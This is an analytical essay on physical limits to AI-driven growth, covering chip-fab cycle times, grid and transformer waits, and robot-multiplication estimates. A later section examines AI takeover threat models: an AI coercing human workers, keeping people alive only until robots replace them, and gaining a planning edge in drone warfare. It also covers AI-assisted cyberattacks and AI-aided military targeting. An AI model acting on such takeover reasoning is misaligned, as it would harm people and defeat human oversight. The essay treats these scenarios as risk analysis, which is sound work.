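A wafer goes through hundreds of steps. Machines add a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and clean the surface, then repeat much of the sequence for the next layer. *Raw processing time* is how long all of these steps would take if the wafer never had to wait for a machine. Engineers compare it with the actual time:

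flow factor = total time in the factory / raw processing time

Making a semiconductor wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and up to 20 for advanced chips, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. The flow factor, which is the total time divided by the processing time, is commonly between two and four. With a flow factor of three, a wafer that takes 12 weeks spends four weeks in processing and eight waiting.

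The printing machines cause a lot of the waiting. Every wafer returns to them dozens of times, so wafers at the start of the process queue with others that are nearly complete. When one of these machines breaks down, it delays work on many layers, and after the repair many wafers reach the next machine together. Furnaces cause another delay because they process several lots at once. If a furnace holds six lots and one arrives every hour, the first waits five hours and the average wait is two and a half.

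Factories could shorten the queues by buying more machines, but the most advanced printing machines cost well over $150 million. A $200 million machine written off over five years costs about $4,600 an hour, whether or not it is working. Owners therefore keep such machines very busy and accept the long queues that result.

An urgent lot can jump these queues and finish in perhaps half the normal time, while the other lots wait longer. Any one wafer therefore physically needs well under 12 weeks, but the factory can't give every wafer priority. As with the cans of cola, shorter waits would not by themselves produce more chips. They would mainly help development, because engineers perfect a new process through successive trial runs and have to wait for each one to finish.

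Researchers have tried to use machine learning to schedule factory work better. In 2023, Pierre Tassel and colleagues trained a system to choose which lot each machine should process next in a simulated large factory. Orders finished sooner and were late less often than under the usual rules. In 2025, Patrick Stöckermann and colleagues tested learned scheduling on both public factory models and data from real factories. On the public models, it reduced lateness by more than 10 per cent and raised output by a smaller amount. With the real data, it reduced lateness by at most about 4 per cent and raised output by at most about 1 per cent.

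All of these tests were simulations. The smaller gains are probably the better guide to real factories, which have more complications and whose engineers have spent years tuning the rules. Still, 1 per cent more output from a factory that cost $20 billion is worth roughly as much as $200 million of new buildings and machines.

### Building the chip factory itself

A company that needs much more than 1 per cent has to build another factory. In a 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey examined factories built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was about 650 days in Taiwan and 740 in the United States. American projects had become slower, averaging about 920 days in the 2010s.

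Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, says that building one takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The factories contain largely the same machines, so physical limits can explain very little of the difference. Taiwanese builders get permits sooner, often work round the clock, and can move experienced crews from one factory to the next. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that permits took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, and that the company had to help draw up about 18,000 rules because the local ones did not cover such a factory.

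An AI could prepare permit applications, check designs against the rules and teach new crews, but it could not make officials decide faster or persuade neighbours to accept building work at night. Even if builders copied Taiwanese practice perfectly, construction would still take more than a year and a half, and nobody has shown how much of that time is physically necessary.

### What holds up data centres

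Data centres need chips, memory and a lot of electricity, so they run into several of these limits at once. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice what they used in 2025 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the agency counted 93 large AI data centres with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and that power grids are the main bottleneck.

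Building a data centre often takes less time than building the grid infrastructure to power it. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives two to three years for a data centre and roughly twice as long for a high-voltage line or a new substation. The equipment waiting times in *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter, come from an earlier IEA report.

| Item | Usual wait |
|---|---|
| High-voltage line or substation | 4 to 6 years |
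| Gas turbine | 5 years |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years |

*Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of slides for a June 2026 conference, adds a shortage of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. These shortages have not stopped growth. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of large AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, but that bottlenecks have made the fastest forecasts less likely.

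Planning can help most with grid connections. IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* says that projects such as wind farms, solar farms and batteries, totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, are waiting to connect worldwide. Many will never go ahead, so grid companies could shorten the queue by removing applicants who have no land or money. They can also offer *flexible connections*, in which a customer agrees to use less power when the grid is busy.

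For example, a line might carry 500 megawatts to a town that needs 450 for 50 hours a year and never more than 350 at other times. A data centre that needed constant power all year could draw only 50 megawatts. If it cut its use to 50 during the busy hours, it could draw 150 for the rest of the year without a new line. The busy hours are 0.6 per cent of the year, and the data centre might cover some of them with batteries or by postponing work. An AI could forecast those hours and decide which jobs to postpone.

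Once the existing power lines are full, someone has to build new ones. Better planning can shorten the arguments over routes and permits, but crews still have to put up the towers. Generating power on site, as xAI did in Memphis, avoids the wait for a line. The IEA doubts that on-site generation would be faster on a large scale, because turbines are scarce and a reliable supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. A 500-megawatt site would need 650 to 850 megawatts of generators.

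The wait for transformers and turbines depends mainly on how much their makers can produce. Standard designs would help, because a factory could build a transformer before it had a buyer, and a customer whose project was late could pass its order to another buyer. This would make better use of the available machines but wouldn't add many. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, manufacturers are cautious about building new factories, no doubt partly because they fear demand could fall before the factories have paid for themselves.

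Memory and packaging plants can increase output a little through better scheduling and more by reducing defects. If a packaging line raises the share of good units from 90 to 95 per cent, it delivers 5.6 per cent more from the same machines, processors and memory. Larger increases need new factories. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. A factory begun in December 2026 and built at the average Taiwanese pace would start production in about September 2028 and finish its first wafers around three months later.

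## Robots: whether AI can multiply its own hardware

Memory chips, transformers and turbines are scarce largely because new factories take years to build. Robots that could build factories, including factories for more robots, might remove that limit. Davidson and Hadshar call this loop an industrial explosion and estimate that the number of robots might at first double in about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to start multiplying its own hardware only after it has taken over most intellectual work, and they expect this to go more slowly than the improvement of AI itself. A company that has trained a capable AI can run millions of copies straight away, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot design would need years to build millions of robots. Robot technology also improves more slowly. They think its efficiency doubles every one to four years, compared with every year or less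 for AI algorithms.

In their account, AI first directs human workers until they can't work any more efficiently. Robots then take over the physical work, and eventually a whole network of factories can reproduce itself without human labour, though no single robot would copy itself. Some machines would make motors, others would make the steel for the motors, and many would look nothing like a person. In the last stage, nanotechnology, microscopic machines do the building, because small things are quicker to make.

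The world's stock of robots is growing slowly. Davidson and Hadshar say it took six years to double most recently. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the stock of industrial robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025, to five million. At that rate, the next doubling would take eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, but the stock grew by about 410,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

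These figures reflect how many robots firms wanted, which may be far fewer than manufacturers could have made. Most industrial robots can do only a few jobs. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled in about two years when demand was strong.

### An estimate from what factories produce

Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI controls today's machines as skillfully as people control their own bodies. They first compare the value of what factories make in a year with the value of the factories themselves. If $1 billion of factories can make $1 billion of new factories and machines in a year, the stock can double in that time.

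For American manufacturing in 2022, they give $2.6 billion of output and $5.4 billion of capital. Both figures should be in trillions. According to data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reproduced in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* table, manufacturers' value added, which is their sales minus what they paid for materials and services, was $2.67 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, another copy of the bureau's data, puts their fixed assets at $5.46 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio:

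capital / yearly output = 5.46 / 2.67 = 2.05 years

This treats the new factories as idle until the stock has doubled. If they start producing as soon as they are finished, growth compounds, and the doubling time is

T = 0.69 / (y − d)

Here y is yearly output per dollar of capital, d is the share of the capital that wears out each year, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With y = 0.49 and no wear, the capital doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of it wears out each year, it doubles in 1.8 years.

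Davidson and Hadshar adjust their two-year doubling time for several factors. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, though a few ambitious ones have taken less. Human labour makes up about half the cost of producing machinery, and robots would also cost something, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. They also assume that better management by AI would cut the doubling time to between a quarter and a half of its length, which brings it to a year or less.

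That last correction is the weakest step because it uses the same evidence as their tenfold estimate for AI-directed workers. Without it, their answer would be about two years. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories, which would have to grow too. But the bureau's figure for fixed assets includes intellectual property such as drug research, so the machines and buildings are worth less than $5.46 trillion.

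### An estimate from a robot's wages

Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They suppose that a robot could do six times as much work, with a factor of three for working day and night and a factor of two for working as well as the best people. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot priced at $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

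The $100,000 includes only a small payment towards the factory, because the factory's owner can spread its cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, each generation would need new factories almost at once and would have to pay for them in one year, not ten. Davidson and Hadshar therefore multiply the factory's share of the price by ten years divided by the doubling time. In thousands of dollars, with s as the factory's share of the price and T in years, a robot has paid for itself when

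240T = 100(1 − s) + 100s × 10/T

| Factory's share of the robot's price | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| One fifth | 13 months |
| One half | 19 months |
| All of it | 24 months |

Even in the extreme case, the estimated doubling time is only about two years. But building quickly also costs more. New factories take one to two years to build, and doubling the robots in five months would require finishing each factory in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems largely disappear at a doubling time of around two years. They then allow for AI replacing the engineers and managers who account for perhaps half of a robot's cost, and again reach about a year or less. Elsewhere in the same note they say "on the order of a few years", which better reflects the method's precision.

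The method also values robot labour at today's wages. A firm pays a machinist $40,000 because the machinist has a lathe to work at. If robots multiplied faster than lathes, the extra robots would have little to do and their labour would be worth much less. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the factory method.

### Counting everything a factory needs

A better calculation would include the lathes, the steel in them and the electricity that runs them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, combines the American government's input-output tables with figures for the equipment each industry owns. The tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it uses all its output to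 expand.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, sets out the calculation in detail. The table below shows the doubling times, in months, implied by its growth rates. The middle column assumes that every plant runs day and night with normal stops for maintenance, and the last column assumes that no machine ever stops.

| Added to the model, one after another | Current hours | Day and night | No stops at all |
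|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

These results support Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a doubling time of about a year, and they don't assume that AI manages factories better than people do. Another post in the series finds that better use of known production methods would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. That includes building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and choosing the cheapest method from any period since 1947.

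The one-year figure is for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. To get there, the United States would have to raise machinery from 1.1 to 17 per cent of its output, and construction from under 5 to almost 20 per cent. According to the second part of the series, the present economy can't switch at once because it makes too little of the equipment needed to make more equipment. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

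Energy may be the hardest part. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. If it ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage, it would double in 18 months rather than 11, not counting construction delays. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and the author agreed. More batteries would slow growth further.

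One reader thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle. The author replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could spend far more on them, but admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables. Chips' small share of the cost is not very reassuring, since a missing $5 valve can stop a $1 million machine. The model also relies on an estimate that matching a human brain takes about a million billion calculations a second, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

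### Whether growth would keep accelerating

Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot stock's doubling time to shrink. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. They reason that if robots became twice as easy to make, the stock would grow twice as fast.

The paper has no reliable curve for how the cost of robots falls as production grows, so it uses figures from other industries. Halving costs has taken 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in computer hardware, 2 to 10 in energy, and about 3 in the economy as a whole. For robots, the paper settles on a range of one to five doublings. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that each later doubling is faster than the one before by a constant factor.

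| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| Never halves | 10 years | 1 year |

Ten doublings would multiply the stock of robots about a thousandfold. The range from one to five therefore changes the time needed to reach that size by less than four years, but it greatly changes how fast robots are multiplying by then.

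Cheaper robots wouldn't be enough to produce this acceleration. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent of the fastest-growing economy's output, and making both robots and computers free would cut the doubling time only from 11 months to 10. Growth would double only if buildings, machinery, metals and power also became twice as easy to produce. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any kind of equipment that improves more slowly could hold back the rest. Construction is the obvious worry, since American chip factories have been taking longer to build. Halving the cost of construction also doesn't necessarily halve the time it takes, because cheaper concrete doesn't harden any faster.

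Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed at which robots could multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains and mature in about a week, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day, so their numbers can double in days. Rats need about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

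They then check whether the Earth could support enough robots to get that far along the curve. If robots ran on 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the planet and each used 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, about a billion times the number of humanoids built so far. If the experience curves held over that billionfold increase, the final doubling would take a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case, and less than a second in the aggressive one. No factory could double in under a second, so the aggressive case mainly shows that the curves can't continue that far. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts a robot's power use at about 1,000 watts, which would allow only a tenth as many robots, even before counting the energy their factories use.

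Animals are evidence that something complex can copy itself within days, but they are very weak evidence of how fast a steel mill could. The estimate depends largely on which animal is chosen. Pigs weigh about as much as people and can double in a few months, but human populations have never doubled in much less than 20 years. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar asked why animals should set an upper limit, since a superintelligence could probably design something better than evolution did. But a factory has a harder task than a fly, because it has to start from ore and sand, while a fly's food already contains the sugars and proteins it needs.

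### Whether bodies or control hold robots back

All these estimates assume robots that can already do everything a manual worker does. Binder argues that such robots will follow soon after an AI that can do all human intellectual work, because hardware is not the bottleneck. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have also used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch.

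This is good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work, but not that they can do it quickly. As Binder says, remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. That could be because it still needed an operator, so it saved no wages, or because the work was much slower than by hand. An AI would remove the need for an operator but wouldn't necessarily make the work faster.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk magazine, 2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when the world will have *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, power stations and chip factories to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. Cotra works at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI.

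Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years, gives a median of 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra thinks robots are of little use today mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, as was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks their hardware is also far from good enough. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so an AI has no data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

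Lee is at least as concerned about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. They worked well when Lee saw them six years earlier, and they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee tentatively attributes this to reliability, maintenance and thin profits.

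Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is more of a software example. Lee recalls that its cars could handle 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. Even with the technology working, the company needs years to build enough cars and get permission to run them. Cotra can fairly cite the slow improvement as evidence that control is the bottleneck, since the cars themselves were good enough all along.

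Lee and Cotra are close on how fast robots could multiply once one matches a human body in cost and durability. Lee expects the growth from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asks whether a trend of yearly doubling would continue. Starting from 10,000 robots, that trend would produce 100 million in about 13 years and a billion in about 17, which is within Lee's range. Most of their disagreement is therefore about when that growth can start, and whether the robots already on sale count as the start.

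Lee and Binder also disagree about the last few tasks that robots can't do. Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people carry parts to the machines or repair them. Binder argues that this would hardly matter, because if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. When Cotra made a similar suggestion, Lee replied that the remaining tasks are spread all over the world, and a person needed at a mine in Chile has to be in Chile. At a mine with 200 workers, 1 per cent of the work is two full-time jobs. But keeping one person on site day and night takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so output per worker would rise at most 50-fold rather than 100-fold.

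### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong, and have never written most of it down.

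Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on those jobs long before then, because automating them is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and learn from its mistakes. This second argument depends on how quickly the AI can detect its mistakes. A wafer takes about 12 weeks to go through a chip factory, so an engineer who can judge a setting only from the finished chip gets about four attempts a year. Measuring wafers between steps would reveal many errors sooner, and the factory could try different settings on different wafers.

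Lee then asks whether a chip factory would run dramatically faster without its people, and if not, why automating it would be so profitable. Lee is probably right to doubt that existing factories would speed up much, since learned scheduling added at most about 1 per cent to their output in simulations. Cotra largely accepts this, but expects the profit to come from building more factories. Collier points out that American chip projects have struggled to find trained staff. An AI that supplied the missing skills might help a company open its next factory sooner, even if each factory ran no faster.

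Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. A very intelligent AI might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee agrees that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch and match a bird's efficiency.

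### The evidence from recent robots

Humanoid robots are becoming cheaper and more common, but they are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, compared with the 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed. According to Binder, the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, costs about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to cut the price of its full-size Optimus to $20,000. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because companies make so few of them. Prices are falling mainly because of cheaper motors and larger production runs, which doesn't show that the robots can do useful work.

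Robots have improved most dramatically at running. In April 2026, a robot made by the phone company Honor won a half marathon for humanoids in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026) gives the human record as 57 minutes and 20 seconds, and the previous year's winning robot time as two hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, more than three times as long as Honor's.

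Fortune (2026) reports that another Honor robot, steered by remote control, crossed the line first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. According to Macao News' *Shenzhen's Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon* (2026), the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to 57 minutes and 59 seconds. Since the steered robot was faster, navigation software can't explain the speed. Hardware evidently helped a great deal. In PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026), an Honor engineer describes legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system, which would let the motors work hard for longer without overheating. But both robots also needed good software to keep their balance at that speed, and the race doesn't show how much the hardware and the balance software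 each contributed.

Running is also a poor test of whether a robot can do factory work. Lee points out that dancing and other large movements are fairly easy for robots because these movements are mostly a matter of physics, while handling objects is much harder.

Table tennis is closer to handling, because the robot has to judge a moving object and strike it precisely. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm on rails had won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat every beginner and just over half of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones. The gain came from software, since the arm was a standard industrial model and the AI had learned to control it from simulation and recorded play. Hardware contributed to the losses, because delays in sensing and moving made very fast balls hard to return.

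Sorting parcels gives a cleaner comparison because the hardware stayed the same. In 2025, the American company Figure trained its humanoid robot to pick up packages and turn them so that a scanner could read the label. When the company increased the training data from 10 hours of human demonstrations to 60, the time per package fell from about 6.8 seconds to 4.3. This supports Cotra, since the robot's body could evidently work much faster than its earlier software allowed. Binder likewise notes that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

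Figure's trial at a BMW factory in South Carolina gives more support to Lee. Over 11 months, the company says, its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. They had to complete each cycle in 84 seconds to keep up with the production line. The forearm, where the designers had packed many moving parts and wires into a small space, failed most often, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. If a single robot had done all the work, it would have run for about 16 per cent of those 11 months. The trial didn't aim for round-the-clock work, but it is far from proving that humanoids can do it.

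Robots are also still slow. In early 2026, the Chinese manufacturer UBTech said that its Walker S2 humanoid was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person at tasks such as stacking boxes. The robot can change its own battery in about three minutes, which should help it work longer hours. If it worked at 40 per cent of human pace for 20 hours a day, seven days a week, it would do as much as 1.4 people on 40-hour weeks. At $40,000 a year per worker, that is worth $56,000 a year, less than a quarter of the $240,000 that Davidson and Hadshar assume.

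Whether such robots could pay for more robots depends heavily on their price and how long they last. If repairs and the cost of new buildings are ignored, the formula used for factories gives a doubling time of almost 12 years for robots that cost $100,000 each if half wear out every year, and just under two years if only a fifth do. At $30,000 each, their number could double in about six months even if half wore out every year, but nobody could build the factories to make them that quickly.

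## Whether a physical speed limit reduces catastrophic risk

Robots that take years to multiply offer some reassurance about AI. Even if an AI became far cleverer than people within months, it might not be able to overpower them until it had enough machines. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that wanted to overpower people would need many machines under its control.
2. Those machines would take years to build.
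3. People would see the factories going up.
4. They would then have time to stop the AI.

Part of the case that a physical speed limit reduces catastrophic risk is well supported. Even in Taiwan, a chip factory takes more than a year and a half to build. A factory also needs land, a power supply and a large workforce, so it is much harder to hide than a change to an AI model inside an existing data centre.

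Critics reject different steps in the argument that a physical speed limit reduces catastrophic risk. Ajeya Cotra doubts that an AI would need many machines of its own, because it could direct people instead. Charles Jones points to serious harms that need hardly any new machines. Davidson and Hadshar, like Binder, dispute that building the machines would take many years, since they expect an automated economy to double in about a year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a future in which people see automation spreading and still don't stop it.

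Seeing the factories may not help much either. Companies would probably build robots openly for profit, and a robot factory looks the same from outside whether or not its AI is safe.

### Machines and people an AI could already use

In a debate with Lee on self-sufficient AI, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people to keep running. If everyone died tomorrow, the power stations would stop, and so would the data centres. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have good reason not to kill everyone until robots could do the work those people do.

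That doesn't prevent an AI from taking power and keeping people at work. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions to workers who wear cameras and earpieces. This could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Lee thinks such a system would take tens of millions of workers, and doubts that they would put up with it.

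If the AI needed tens of millions of workers, a general strike could stop it. Cotra worries that as robots take over more of the work, the AI might need only thousands of people, or hundreds, and might get by with those it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Lee doesn't think the number could fall that low while mines and cables all over the world still needed human workers.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, answer the objection that AI has no body by pointing out that it can act through software, organisations and the people who follow its advice. How much it can do depends partly on what people allow. For example, someone has a chance to refuse a payment if the AI can only recommend it, but not if the AI has permission to make it.

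### A lead in planning between equal forces

Better planning can also decide a fight between two sides with the same machines. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester described a simple model in which each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units firing at it. If A and B are the sizes of two forces with equally good weapons, and k is the rate at which each unit destroys enemies, then

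dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by B gives the same result, −kAB, so A² and B² fall at the same rate. The difference A² − B² therefore stays constant throughout the fight.

If 100 drones meet 100 identical ones, the two sides destroy each other. But if a better planner can catch the enemy in two groups of 50, one after the other, the first fight leaves it with √(100² − 50²), or about 87 drones, and the second leaves it with about 71. The planner destroys the whole enemy force and loses fewer than a third of its own drones, without any advantage in hardware.

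Planning can't fully replace force, so an AI that controlled no weapons would first have to get some. By the same formula, five drones could destroy only about 25 of the 100, even if they fought them one at a time. The model also leaves out retreat and concealment, and a competent enemy would try to keep its forces together. The example therefore applies best to a war between two states of similar strength, where each would have a strong reason to let AI plan its operations.

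### Weak links and harm

Jones argues that the weak links that slow the benefits of AI may speed up its risks. Firms must automate nearly every link in a chain to get the largest gains, but damage to just one link can cause large losses.

Suppose an economy in the weak-links model depends on ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If x is the amount of each task done relative to today, total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/x.

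| Change to one of the ten tasks | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Grows tenfold | +10% |
| Grows without limit | +11% |
| Falls to a tenth | −47% |
| Stops completely | −100% |

Jones gives the examples of a criminal or terrorist using a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Neither attack would require a new factory, so a shortage of robots could hold back economic growth for decades without delaying such an attack.

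A real economy wouldn't stay at zero, because people would find substitutes. If card payments failed, shops could take cash, and banks could restore their records from copies. Substitution is much easier over a year than over a day, so much of the damage would be temporary. But physical limits also slow repairs. If an attack destroyed large transformers, replacing them would usually take two to three years.

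An attack also fails if any essential step fails. Someone who wanted to create a dangerous virus would still have to grow and test it. Better advice from AI might make each step less likely to fail, but it would not remove the laboratory work.

How far damage spreads depends on how closely systems are connected. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that an AI in a closed setting probably poses less severe risks than one linked to many other systems, where one failure can set off others. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a single action could start such a cascade, but they want a specific account of how it would spread and why safeguards would fail. They also note that even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many different places and conditions.

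### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Recent cyberattacks have needed little or no new hardware. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using software originally designed to test an organisation's defences, which lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them.

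The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. They could find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

This suggests that many attackers had been limited mainly by the labour of searching. Suppose one organisation in 200 has a particular security weakness, and a criminal needs a day to check each organisation. The criminal will find the weakness about once every 200 days. Agents that check 1,000 organisations a day, running on computers that already exist, will find it about five times a day.

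The attacks are still far from catastrophic. According to Martin, they are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later tools may be quieter. He also says good security practice can prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. But David Chismon, one of the agency's technical chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

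### Choosing targets in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers evidence about planning with physical machines. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sensors, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or weapons could strike them. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before it existed.

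Choosing targets had been much slower than it needed to be. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon project that produced Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If collection were instant, they could work up to 33 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. CSIS also describes exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000 people.

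The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that AI cut the time for intelligence to reach aircrew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, though the aircraft flew no faster.

Planning was therefore probably what limited the pace of strikes before Maven, at least at the start of a war. However, the tenfold comparison does not hold hardware fixed, and planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets long in advance. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

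The pace also fell, to 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor. Breaking Defense reports 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day, about a third of the first day's total. Aircraft, crews and munitions may have become the limit, or American forces may have run short of worthwhile targets. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

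Iran was still fighting in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The war is a reason not to rely too heavily on Lanchester's model, in which a side always wins if it destroys enough of the enemy's units.

Faster planning also leaves less time to catch mistakes. If 20 people each spent a 12-hour shift only checking targets, they could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes of one person's time. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 people, including 120 children. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the military had not properly updated its intelligence record after the site changed.

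AI's role in the strike is disputed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision.

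These accounts could all be true if the software relied on an old record and a person then approved the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't yet tell whether this happened. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions. He said AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does.

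### Which threats a physical limit delays

How much protection a physical limit gives depends on what an attacker would have to build.

| Threat | New hardware needed | Delay from physical limits |
|---|---|---|
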